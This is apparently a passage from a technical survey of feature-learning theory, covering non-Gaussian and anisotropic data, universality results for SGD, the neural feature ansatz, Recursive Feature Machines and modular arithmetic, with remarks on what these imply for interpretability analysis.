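Two methods can have similar error rates but rely on different representations, so Dandi and colleagues also compared the representations. During training, they took the eight leading singular directions in each layer of a four-layer network and measured how much the functions defined by these directions overlapped with those Neural LoFi had selected. The comparison used 10,000 held-out images and corrected for the overlap present before training. When they trained the layers one at a time, each layer's overlap with Neural LoFi's selection rose during that layer's training phase and then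 stayed roughly constant. When they trained all layers together, as is usual, the distinct stages disappeared. The joint comparison covered only the first 200 steps, and eight directions per layer provide little information about the weaker ones.

Dandi and colleagues also tested a formula that predicts how many images are needed for each eigenvector to emerge from the noise. They computed eigenvectors from random subsets of the images and compared them with those from all 60,000. The overlap rose sharply near the predicted number, so recovery thresholds also occur on real photographs, at least for Neural LoFi's own eigenvectors. The experiment did not test for these thresholds in a network trained by gradient descent.

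In a convolutional version, the first layer's eigenvectors are small pixel patterns that a person can view. The leading eigenvector responded to colour, and later ones to local contrast and edges, much like the early filters of networks trained by gradient descent. In deeper layers, one of the selected features responded to increasingly specific patterns.

The vectors themselves cannot be read in this way beyond the first layer. Dandi and colleagues call them "not directly interpretable" because they depend on the random weights used in the earlier lifts. Each entry of a vector corresponds to one randomly generated unit, so the same procedure would return different entries with new random weights.

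They propose interpreting the function φ(x) = v·z(x) that a selected vector v defines on inputs. They prove that the first eigenvector's function maximises

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} y_\mu\,\varphi(x_\mu)^2\right|$$

among functions of norm one. The norm measures how complex a function is relative to the previous layer's kernel, K(x, x′) = z(x)·z(x′). Later eigenvectors solve the same problem with the added condition that their functions are orthogonal to the earlier ones. Each layer thus selects functions that are simple given the previous layer and whose squares correlate with the label. As the layers get wider, these functions converge to limits that do not depend on the random weights.

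For two networks trained from different seeds, this suggests comparing the values of two such functions on the same inputs, since the coordinates of the vectors have no shared meaning. Even a reproducible function need not correspond to a concept people would recognise, because functions are selected only for being simple in the kernel's sense and correlated with the label. The convergence result also requires the selected eigenvalues to be well separated from the rest of the spectrum, which is difficult for weak directions when strengths follow a power law. With β = 1, the hundredth and hundred-and-first eigenvalues differ by only about 1 per cent.

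## What changes when the data are not Gaussian

Most of the theorems above assume isotropic Gaussian inputs. Real data can depart from this in three ways: the inputs can be Gaussian but have unequal variances or correlated coordinates, their coordinates can have non-Gaussian distributions, or they can be sequences of discrete tokens.

### Unequal variances and correlations

Suppose the label is y = x₁, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The true direction is (1, 0), but the label-weighted mean, which is the average of yx, is (1, 0.9), 42 degrees away. More data does not remove this error, because the error is in the average itself. For a label u·x, the label-weighted mean is Σu, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so multiplying by the inverse of Σ recovers u.

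Neural networks make the same error at the start of training. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, prove that one full-batch gradient step turns the first layer towards the label-weighted mean. If the true direction is random and data are plentiful, the cosine between the two is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/d}},$$

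which equals 1 only if Σ is a multiple of the identity. If 1,000 inputs form 500 pairs, each with a correlation of 0.9, the cosine is 1/√1.81 = 0.74, which is again 42 degrees.

Further training corrects the direction, but slowly. In the two-input example, a linear model trained by gradient descent learns the part of u along (1, 1) 19 times as fast as the part along (1, −1), because the inputs have variance 1.9 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. When it has learned 99 per cent of the fast part, it has learned only about 21 per cent of the slow part. By then the error has fallen by 97 per cent, but the weights still point 33 degrees away from the true direction.

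Checking predictions on the same kind of data would not reveal this, because readings along (1, 0.9) have a correlation of 0.98 with x₁. That correlation would drop to 0.44 on a dataset where x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of −0.9 instead. The same applies to probes that subtract one class mean from another. If a property holds whenever x₁ is positive, the difference of means also points along (1, 0.9). This vector resembles a representation vector because it shows how the activations vary with the property. The covariance-corrected vector is the better probe.

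Some optimisers make the correction during training, such as KFAC, which multiplies each layer's gradient by an estimate of the inverse covariance of that layer's inputs. In the experiments of Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, Adam and batch normalisation helped only slightly. Another option is to whiten the inputs, or transform them so that their covariance is the identity. But the label then depends on the whitened inputs through the direction Σ^(1/2)u, which in the example is 32 degrees from (1, 0). If the correlation is −0.9, this direction is 32 degrees away on the other side. A direction found in whitened coordinates therefore does not carry over to a new dataset unless the analyst converts it back to the original coordinates.

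With a nonlinear link function, unequal variances can prevent gradient descent from learning the true direction. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, study Gaussian inputs with a "spike", a single direction along which the variance is 1 + κ times the variance in all others. They prove that a ReLU neuron whose weights stay on the unit sphere can fail to learn the true direction even when the spike lies along it, so that the inputs alone carry information about it. The result holds when the information exponent k is above 2 and the spike has moderate size, which for k = 3 means κ up to about √d, or 32 in d = 1,000 dimensions. With probability at least 0.99, the neuron's overlap with the true direction then never rises above the order of 1/√d, even with unlimited data.

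The cause is the neuron's average squared output, which is a term in the squared loss. On isotropic data, this term is the same for every unit weight vector. With a spike, it grows with the overlap m, so reducing the loss pushes the neuron away from the spike. Near m = 0, this push is proportional to m, while the labels' pull toward the spike is proportional to only m^(k−1).

Dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does, removes the push. A large aligned spike then makes learning much easier. When κ is of order d, so that the spike holds about half of the total variance, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues need about d³ examples whatever the information exponent. If they also multiply the gradient by the inverse covariance, they need only about d. The comparable result for isotropic data requires d^k. For k = 5 and d = 1,000, that is 10¹⁵ examples, compared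 with a billion for normalisation alone and a thousand with the inverse covariance as well. A weak spike that is poorly aligned with the true direction does not reduce the number of examples in this way.

Ordinary training does not confine weights to a sphere. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, prove that plain SGD succeeds on Gaussian data with general covariance, without estimating the covariance. This does not directly contradict the negative result, because they use a correlation loss, which lacks the term that caused the push. For k of 3 or more, the number of steps they need is roughly

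$$T \approx \frac{D}{m_0^{2(k-2)}}, \qquad D = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{u^\top \Sigma u},$$

where D acts as an effective dimension and m₀ is the initial correlation between the neuron's readings and the true ones. On isotropic data, D = d and m₀ ≈ 1/√d, which gives the familiar d^(k−1).

If the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in 1,000 dimensions, and u is the direction of largest variance, then D is 7.5 and m₀ is about 0.37. For k = 3 the formula gives about 60 steps, ignoring constants, instead of a million. But the theorem requires the variance along u to be comparable to the largest variance, so it gives no guarantee for directions in which the inputs hardly vary. The paper's lower bound also does not cover variances that fall this quickly.

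Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) study the low-variance directions in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*. Their label is (u·x)², and the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^(−a) with a > 1. They analyse gradient descent with exact averages and tiny steps, and find that it leaves the region of near-zero overlap quickly, in time of order log d, but then slows down. Near the end of training, coordinate i of the weights approaches its true value at a rate proportional to its variance, so for a = 2 the hundredth coordinate converges 10,000 times more slowly than the first.

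Here too, the loss can be misleading. If a = 2, d = 1,000 and the true direction u has random coordinates, the first ten coordinates account for 94 per cent of the variance of u·x but typically only 1 per cent of the squared length of u. A network that had learned only these ten would produce readings that correlated at 0.97 with the true ones, although its weights would be 84 degrees from u.

Unequal variances speed up the learning of high-variance directions, slow down the learning of low-variance ones, and change the direction recovered from a partly trained network or an uncorrected estimator. In principle, the labels may still contain enough information to recover the subspace. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2025) analyses two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with added noise. The number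 of examples needed grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, which can be far below the input dimension d, and does not depend on the information or generative exponent. However, computing time may grow exponentially with the effective dimension in the worst case.

### Coordinates that are not Gaussian

The Gaussian results can fail even when the inputs have equal variances and zero correlations. Suppose the label is y = x₁² − 1. If x₁ is Gaussian, the label varies and the average of y(xxᵀ − I) reveals the first coordinate. If x₁ is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, its mean and variance are the same, but the label is always zero and so carries no information. Other links become easier to learn. The link z³ − 3z has information exponent 3 on Gaussian data, but for z = ±1 it equals −2z, which is linear and therefore as easy to learn as possible.

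These effects weaken when the relevant direction combines many coordinates. Let every coordinate be an independent ±1 variable and let the label be (u·x)² − 1 for a unit vector u. The label's variance is

$$2\Big(1 - \sum_i u_i^4\Big).$$

This is 0 if u is a single coordinate, 1 if it is an equal mixture of two, and 1.998 if it is an equal mixture of 1,000. The last value is close to the Gaussian value of 2 because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each term.

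*On Single Index Models Beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) proves bounds for online SGD with a known link. If the input distribution is the same in every direction, as with points spread evenly over a sphere, the Gaussian sample counts still hold, up to constant factors. The neuron must start with an overlap above roughly 2√(k/d), where k is the information exponent, but a random start achieves this with a probability that does not shrink as d grows.

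For independent non-Gaussian coordinates, they bound the difference between the actual gradient and the Gaussian one by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^4} + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i u_i^4},$$

where w is the neuron's weight vector. Each term is about 1/√d for a vector spread over all coordinates and 1 for a single coordinate. When k = 2, the signal at the start of training is also about 1/√d, so a fortunate start can overcome the discrepancy. When k = 3, the signal is only about 1/d. Bruna and colleagues compared the two cases on uniformly distributed coordinates. SGD reliably found the direction for a link with k = 2. For the third Hermite polynomial it converged quickly on Gaussian inputs, but on uniform ones it often never left the region of near-zero overlap. Their argument for k = 2 with independent coordinates is not a complete proof, because it relies on a conjecture that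 SGD avoids weight vectors concentrated on a few coordinates.

Non-Gaussian data can also reveal directions that isotropic Gaussian data would hide. Independent component analysis relies on this, and Goldt and co-authors have studied how neural networks use it. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish isotropic Gaussian inputs from inputs with the same mean and covariance but a non-Gaussian distribution along one hidden direction. The networks learned the task from about d² examples. With that many examples, a model with fixed random features did no better than guessing.

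For a single neuron trained by online SGD, such a direction is harder to find and requires about d³ examples. *Sliding Down the Stairs* by Bardone and Goldt (2024) shows how other structure in the data can reduce this number. Suppose one class of inputs has unusually high variance along a direction u and a non-Gaussian distribution along another direction v. The overlap with u grows quickly. Early in training, the overlap with v changes at a rate of roughly

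$$\dot m_v \approx c\, m_u + c'\, m_v^3.$$

The constant c is positive if the hidden variables that generate the structure along u and v are positively correlated, and zero if they are independent. If they are independent, only the cubic term remains, and it starts at about d^(−3/2). If they are positively correlated, m_v grows along with m_u, and about d log² d examples are enough to learn both directions. For d = 1,000, this reduces the number of examples needed from a billion to about 48,000. The angle between u and v does not produce this effect. In a simulation with a two-layer network in 128 dimensions, correlation reduced the number of steps before the network used v from about a million to about 10,000. This resembles a staircase, but the intermediate step comes from the inputs rather than the link function.

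*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, also learn means and covariances before higher-order structure. Correlated hidden variables again help learning. The proof covers a denoiser with one hidden unit and data with one or two non-Gaussian directions.

There is some evidence that image networks favour non-Gaussian directions. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) tracked the first-layer filters of three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The excess kurtosis of the filters' readings, which is zero for a Gaussian variable and large for one with heavy tails, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, just as edge-detecting filters appeared. Independent component analysis finds similar filters without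 labels. The timing does not prove that the networks formed these filters because the readings were non-Gaussian, but it weakens the inference that a direction matters to the output if the weights consistently point along it. That inference is safe on isotropic Gaussian data, where only the labels distinguish one direction from another. On photographs, the weights may point along a direction partly because of the inputs.

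Non-Gaussian coordinates can speed up learning when higher-order structure exposes a direction, but they can slow or stop it when they weaken the signal in the labels. They can also draw the weights towards directions that are unusual in the inputs but irrelevant to the labels.

### How far universality extends

The best defence of the Gaussian assumption is a universality theorem, which shows that a whole class of distributions leads to the same training dynamics. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove one for online SGD under these conditions:

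- The step size is of order 1/d or smaller, and in the standard case training lasts for a number of steps proportional to d.
- The loss is smooth and depends on the input only through a fixed number of projections. This includes multi-index models and two-layer networks of fixed width.
- The input coordinates are independent, with equal variances and enough finite moments. The inputs may also come from several classes with different means.
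- The initial weights and the true directions (or class means) are spread out, with no coordinate much larger than 1/√d.

As d grows, the overlaps among the weights and the true directions then follow the same differential equation as they would on Gaussian data with the same means and variances. This is again due to the central limit theorem, because the loss depends on the inputs only through sums of many small terms. Most of the proof shows that SGD keeps the weights spread out for the whole run.

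The label x₁² − 1 is consistent with the theorem because it depends on only one coordinate. Gheissari and Jagannath also show that the conclusion can fail if the initial weights are concentrated on a few coordinates, even for the standard problem of recovering a direction from squared measurements.

A more serious limit concerns the small fluctuations around fixed points of the differential equation. Zero overlap is a fixed point whenever the information exponent is 2 or more, and a random start lies only about 1/√d away from it. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that the fluctuations there are not universal. Their example uses the link He₃ + He₂, a true direction with equal coordinates, and skewed inputs, with a nonzero third moment μ₃.

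The He₂ part alone, y = (u·x)² − 1, shows why. The average of yxᵢ is μ₃uᵢ². For Gaussian inputs μ₃ is zero, so there is no degree-one signal. For skewed inputs and uᵢ = 1/√d, the label-weighted mean is (μ₃/√d)u. This is tiny, but as large as the overlap from which training starts, so it can affect the escape from zero. If the coordinates of u had the same size but random signs, the label-weighted mean would have the same length but point along (1, 1, …, 1), almost perpendicular to u.

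When the information exponent is 1, the universality theorem covers learning from a random start, because the solution of the differential equation moves away from zero overlap by itself. For higher exponents, the theorem covers what happens after weak recovery, but the search before that point uses nearly all the examples. When the exponent is 3 or more, the search also takes far more steps than the theorem allows. The theorem therefore gives the least support to the sample counts that make the Gaussian theory distinctive.

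*High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) covers SGD that reuses training examples. Its results allow non-Gaussian data but still require independent coordinates and isotropic covariance.

### Sequences of tokens

Text differs from all of these examples because its inputs are discrete. One way to represent a token numerically is a one-hot vector, which has one coordinate for each entry in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that occurs and 0 everywhere else. Any function f of a single token is then linear in this vector, since

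$$f(\text{token}) = \sum_v f(v)\,x_v.$$

The distinction between a linear link and a cubic one disappears, and every function of one token defines a direction. Difficulty depends instead on the number of tokens that interact. The meaning of "not good" is not the sum of separate contributions from "not" and "good", so a model of it needs products of coordinates from two positions. The average of such a product is the frequency of the corresponding pair of tokens. This is the simplest case of a correspondence between the frequencies of short token sequences and the moments of embedding vectors, which Barez and colleagues attribute to Belrose and colleagues.

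Transformers learn these interactions roughly in order of how many tokens they involve. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built copies of a text dataset that preserve interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order. During training, the prediction error on low-order interactions levelled off while the model was still learning higher-order ones. This matches the sequence in Gaussian theory and in the work on image data, although order here means the number of interacting tokens rather than the polynomial degree. The result doesn't establish that the Gaussian sample counts apply.

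Token frequencies are also very uneven. If the r-th most common of 50,000 tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/r, the most common makes up about 9 per cent of text and the 10,000th about 0.0009 per cent. Plain gradient descent updates a token's weight in proportion to the token's frequency, so if these two tokens have effects of the same size, the rarer one's weight initially moves about 10,000 times more slowly. Adam scales each weight's steps separately, which should narrow this gap. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the distribution matters in trained transformers too. Chan and colleagues found that models learned from examples in the prompt only when the training data were bursty (the same items recurred close together) and had a long tail of rare classes. Zucchet and colleagues found that models learn facts after a long plateau, which depends on how often each entity appears.

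Solvable models of attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine tokens, typically avoid discreteness by replacing each token with a vector of independent Gaussian coordinates. Here is a small example. Let x₁, …, x_L be L such vectors, let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the label be

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{L} s_j\,(v\cdot x_j), \qquad s_j = \frac{e^{u\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{u\cdot x_k}}.$$

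The direction u determines how much attention each token receives, and v determines what the model reads from it. The average of y(v·xⱼ) is 1/L, so v can be detected from degree-one correlations. The average of y(u·xⱼ) is zero, and u appears only in correlations that also involve v. With two tokens, the average of y(u·x₁)(v·x₁) is about 0.18. This is a staircase, so a learner based on low-degree correlations finds v before u.

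The calculation treats attention as a multi-index model with several input vectors and keeps most of the earlier assumptions, with independent Gaussian tokens, only two relevant directions and one layer. In real text, tokens are discrete, neighbouring tokens depend on each other, and a few tokens are far more common than the rest. Discreteness changes which functions count as simple. Uneven frequencies speed up the learning of common tokens and slow down that of rare ones. Dependence between positions can tilt an estimated direction, as the correlation between x₁ and x₂ did.

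### Language-model activations

Interpretability researchers mostly look for directions in activations, which also vary more in some directions than in others. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues motivate their power law partly by the slow decay of variances in text embeddings. Language model activations also often have a few dominant dimensions, which are coordinates with far larger values than the rest.

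A single dominant coordinate can be enough to undermine the Gaussian approximation. Suppose activations have 1,000 independent coordinates, 999 with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 100. The large coordinate holds 91 per cent of the total variance, and the effective dimension, measured as the total variance divided by the largest coordinate variance, is 1.1. Readings along two perpendicular directions, each spread evenly over all the coordinates, have a correlation of 0.91 or −0.91 because the large coordinate dominates both. The central limit theorem also doesn't ensure that readings are approximately Gaussian, because one term outweighs the rest of the sum. If the large coordinate takes only two values, readings along nearly every direction cluster around two values as well.

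The remedy depends on why the coordinate is large. If it is nearly constant, subtracting the mean removes most of the problem. If it varies, whitening equalises the variances, but the resulting directions then depend on the dataset that supplied the covariance. Neither step makes the coordinates independent, which the universality theorem requires. Whitening also leaves heavy tails in place, such as those of a feature that is absent from most text, and sparse autoencoders rely on this structure.

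## Experiments on trained networks and kernel machines

Real data rarely satisfy the theorems' assumptions, but researchers can still train networks on them and check which directions the weights emphasize. Much of this work compares the weights with the average gradient outer product (AGOP).

### The neural feature ansatz

Take one layer of a trained network, with weight matrix W and input h. The matrix WᵀW records how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input, because vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that this matrix is roughly proportional to the AGOP at the same layer, or, in later versions, to a power of it:

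$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_h f(h_i)\,\nabla_h f(h_i)^\top\Big)^{s}.$$

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to that input. Raising the matrix to the power s keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The 2022 paper uses s = 1, while later papers often use 1/2. The proposal is called the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). If it is right, each layer amplifies the input directions that most affect the output.

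Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices, because random initial weights would have obscured the learned part. On four tasks from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the first-layer correlation ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiling. For a network trained to recognise rosy cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the next four.

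The first layer's inputs are pixel values, so an eigenvector can be viewed as an image. The top eigenvectors of the two matrices looked identical and highlighted the relevant parts of the face. In a network trained to detect glasses, the diagonal of WᵀW showed the shape of a pair of glasses.

The most useful example for a safety analysis is a network that detected lipstick with 91 per cent accuracy. Both matrices put the most weight on the eyes, not the lips. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, accuracy fell by less than 4 per cent. When they replaced the eye region that the AGOP had picked out, it fell by 27 per cent, to slightly above chance. This confirmed the unexpected reliance on the eyes that the AGOP had revealed.

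### How much a correlation establishes

Some agreement between WᵀW and the AGOP is automatic. By the chain rule, the AGOP at a layer's input equals WᵀGW, where G is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the layer's output Wh. If G is close to a multiple of the identity, the AGOP is nearly proportional to WᵀW whether or not the layer has learned anything. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' theorem for deep ReLU networks proves this kind of agreement. It assumes Gaussian inputs and random, infinitely wide later layers, and holds for any first-layer matrix, including an untrained one. The experiments are better evidence that learning matters, since the trained weights correlated more with the AGOP than with the initial weights.

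*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the ansatz for linear networks with L layers, with power s = 1/L. The proof assumes that adjacent layers start out balanced, or that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) balances them during training. Each layer then contributes an equal share of the amplification. If the output is 100 times less sensitive to one direction than to the strongest, that direction's AGOP eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller, but its eigenvalue in WᵀW is only 100 times smaller with two layers and about 6 times smaller with five. In such networks, an analyst looking for weak directions would do better to examine the weights than the AGOP.

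A high correlation is also poor evidence that a matrix captures all the directions in the AGOP. If the AGOP has 1,000 directions with eigenvalues proportional to 1/i², a matrix that contains only the first ten has a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the full one. A matrix with only the first direction still reaches 0.96. The reported correlations therefore mostly measure agreement in the strongest directions.

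For nonlinear networks, Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs,

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0).$$

A network with one neuron per input computes this function exactly, and its WᵀW is the identity. If the inputs are equally likely to fall in each quadrant, the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, and no power of it is proportional to the identity. The AGOP's leading eigenvector points halfway between the two neurons' directions.

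The mismatch grows with the number of inputs. For the same kind of sum over 100 inputs, the AGOP's largest eigenvalue is 101 times each of the others, although the weights treat all the inputs alike. The leading eigenvector is 84 degrees from every neuron's direction. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.20, but their Pearson correlation is exactly 1 because it subtracts each matrix's average entry. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which would not reveal this kind of mismatch.

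A function can also be very sensitive to an input that barely affects its value. Tansley and colleagues consider a target of the form cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂. For n = 10, the first term stays between −0.1 and 0.1, but it oscillates so fast that its average squared slope is 50, compared with 1 for x₂. The target's AGOP is therefore almost entirely in the x₁ direction, even though a predictor that ignores x₁ can be nearly right. Conversely, adding a large constant to a predictor ruins its predictions but leaves its AGOP unchanged.

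The subspace as a whole seems easier to recover than the individual directions and relative weights in these examples. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two to five layers on 20 uniformly distributed input variables, with a target that depended on five directions. The singular values of the first-layer weights reflected this low-dimensional structure at every depth, more accurately with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

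### Recursive Feature Machines

If sensitivity determines which directions a network amplifies, a method without layers or gradient descent should be able to find the same directions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) to do this. It starts from a kernel machine, which predicts the label of x from its similarity to each training example:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K_M(x, x_i), \qquad K_M(x,z) = \exp\!\Big(-\gamma\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\Big).$$

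The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set M to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
2. Solve a linear system for the coefficients αᵢ, so that f fits the training labels.
3. Replace M with the AGOP of f, averaged over the training inputs.
4. Return to step 2 with the new M, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

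In the running example y = z₁z₂, with 1,000 isotropic inputs, the relevant plane at first accounts for 0.2 per cent of the average squared distance between two examples. If the first update gives directions in the plane an eigenvalue of 1 and all other directions 0.01, the plane's share rises to 17 per cent, and the next fit depends much more on the measurements that determine the label.

On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.8 per cent for the same kernel without reweighting and 79.4 per cent for neural networks. On 12 CelebA tasks, the top eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of the first layer of a trained network. The strongest direction in these tasks therefore appears to depend more on the data and labels than on gradient descent.

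The resemblance has limits. This version of the method learns only directions in the input, so it has no counterpart to a network's deeper layers. Pasternak (2025) found in *K-Inverse-RFM* that RFMs performed much worse than neural networks on arithmetic tasks when the labels were noisy or unevenly distributed, or when the inputs had a complicated encoding. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap.

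Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, who also mention the use of RFMs to monitor and steer AI models, work out the linear case exactly. The labels are vectors y = Ex plus noise, where E has low rank and the inputs are isotropic. The predictor is Fx, and each round refits F with a penalty of strength λ after reweighting the inputs by

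$$B = (F^\top F + \varepsilon I)^{1/4}.$$

For a linear predictor, FᵀF is the AGOP, and the small constant ε keeps any direction from vanishing. With unlimited data, the first update identifies the relevant subspace exactly, and later updates only change the weights on its directions, each independently of the others. With n examples, the error in B is of order √(d/n), and it does not build up over the rounds even though every round reuses the same data.

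The limit of this process minimises the squared error plus λ times a smoothed sum of F's singular values, a penalty that favours low rank and so suppresses weak directions. Suppose λ = 0.1, ε = 10⁻⁶, and two directions have strengths 1 and 0.05. The first fit shrinks them to 0.91 and 0.045, and the formula of Cheng and colleagues eventually takes them to 0.90 and about 0.0006. More rounds thus produce a cleaner low-rank matrix by nearly removing a direction that affects the labels. An analyst who cares about completeness should therefore keep the matrix from the first round as well as the last.

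### Finding the subspace before predicting well

Zhu and colleagues prove that the first round can find something even when the target is nonlinear, although its predictor may be poor. In their setting, each of the d input coordinates is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is a polynomial of a fixed number r of linear measurements of the input. They fit kernel ridge regression, a kernel machine with a penalty on complexity, and compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor.

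When n = d^(p+δ), where p is a whole number and δ lies between 0 and 1, the kernel predictor learns only the part of the target of degree p or less, and the higher-degree part remains as prediction error. The top r eigenvectors of the AGOP still recover the central subspace as d grows, under two main conditions.

The low-degree part must depend on every relevant direction. More precisely, the smallest eigenvalue of the AGOP of the link function's Hermite terms up to degree p must stay above a positive constant.

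The second condition concerns coherence, which measures how far the subspace is concentrated on a few input coordinates:

$$\mu(U) = \frac{d}{r}\max_i \lVert U_i\rVert^2,$$

where Uᵢ is the i-th column of U. For a single direction, μ is 1 if all coordinates have equal size and d if only one is nonzero. The theorem requires μ to grow more slowly than d^(1/2+δ/4). For d = 1,000 and δ = 1/2, this allows a coherence of up to about 75, so a single direction must spread over at least 13 coordinates or so, ignoring constants. Without some such condition, the link z² − 1 would be identically zero on Boolean inputs for u = (1, 0, …, 0), as in the previous section.

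One of Zhu and colleagues' test targets is z + He₄(z)/√24, whose two terms have equal variance. The degree-one term contains the direction, so p = 1 is enough. With d = 100 and δ = 1/2, the theorem's rate gives 1,000 examples to find the direction. At that point the predictor still misses half the variance, and learning the rest with the same kernel would take on the order of d⁴, or 100 million, examples. In simulations with 100 inputs, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small while the test error was still large. Further RFM rounds then reduced both. The simulations also included directions with only about four nonzero coordinates. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that recovery works in more cases than the theorem guarantees.

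An analyst therefore can't conclude from poor predictions that the subspace is wrong. But the condition on the low-degree part is a serious restriction. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, the degree-one part involves only u₁. With d^1.5 examples and low coherence, the theorem implies that the AGOP is close to u₁u₁ᵀ, so an analyst would see u₁ clearly and no sign of u₂. This is consistent with the estimate by Dandi and colleagues that an RFM needs about d⁴ examples for their hierarchical target, whose lowest informative degree is four.

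Zhu and colleagues also prove that one RFM update, with a small multiple of the identity added to the AGOP, stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others essentially unchanged. They only conjecture how much this improves the second fit.

### Modular arithmetic

The experiments so far suggest that only a few directions are important, but both networks and RFMs learn something different in modular arithmetic. The task is to compute a + b modulo 61, so that 40 + 30 gives 9. The input is two one-hot vectors, one for each number, with 122 coordinates in total. The models are trained on a random subset of the possible pairs and tested on the rest.

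Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, ran RFMs on this task with s = 1/2. The kernel machine fitted the training pairs perfectly in every round, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for the first eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and had mostly studied it in neural networks trained by gradient descent.

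The square root of the final AGOP had the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & C^\top \\ C & A \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = c_1 I + c_2\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where **1** is the vector of ones and C is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place. (Mallinar and colleagues also use the word for matrices whose rows shift the other way.) Neural networks with one hidden layer learned the same block-circulant structure. Across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the correlation between their WᵀW and the square root of their AGOP was between 0.92 and 0.96.

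Circulant matrices suit this task because their singular vectors are waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the 61 values. A wave of frequency k represents the number a by the angle 2πka/61. Adding two numbers then corresponds to adding their angles, which wrap around a circle just as the sum wraps around at 61. Mallinar and colleagues prove that kernel machines with suitable circulant matrices carry out this calculation exactly. Their proof assumes training on all possible pairs and a separate matrix for each output, so it does not fully explain an RFM, which has one matrix and is trained on only some of the pairs.

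Mallinar and colleagues say that these matrices are not low-rank, and we can quantify this from their form. Apart from the two eigenvalues for directions that are constant within each half of the input, there are 120 eigenvalues, which come in pairs c₁ + σ and c₁ − σ, where σ is a singular value of C. None of them can be negative, so c₁ is at least as large as every σ, and at least 60 eigenvalues are positive. Each pair adds up to 2c₁, so no eigenvalue exceeds one sixtieth of the total of these 120. Accounting for 90 per cent of that total therefore takes at least 54 eigenvectors, so an analyst cannot reduce the matrix to a small subspace without losing much of it.

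Mallinar and colleagues construct a low-dimensional solution with four directions. For addition, one direction is enough, because the answer depends only on the ordinary sum a + b, which is a linear measurement of the input. But the link function would have to jump from 60 back to 0, and neither method learned this solution. The central subspace is also not well defined here, because inputs of this kind do not fill an open region and many different subspaces fit all of them. Training may therefore find a high-dimensional solution even when a low-dimensional description of the target exists. Mallinar and colleagues point to a similar result for parity functions, where one direction is enough but the minimum-norm solutions use several.

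The matrix still explains the computation because it is regular and therefore simple. One row of 61 numbers determines C, so 63 numbers determine all 14,884 entries of the matrix. Those 61 numbers are themselves largely arbitrary. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random block-circulant matrix, an ordinary kernel machine learned the task without any reweighting. Neural networks given the transformed inputs learned it from 17.5 per cent of the pairs within several hundred epochs (passes through the training data), whereas networks given the original inputs did not reach perfect accuracy within 3,000.

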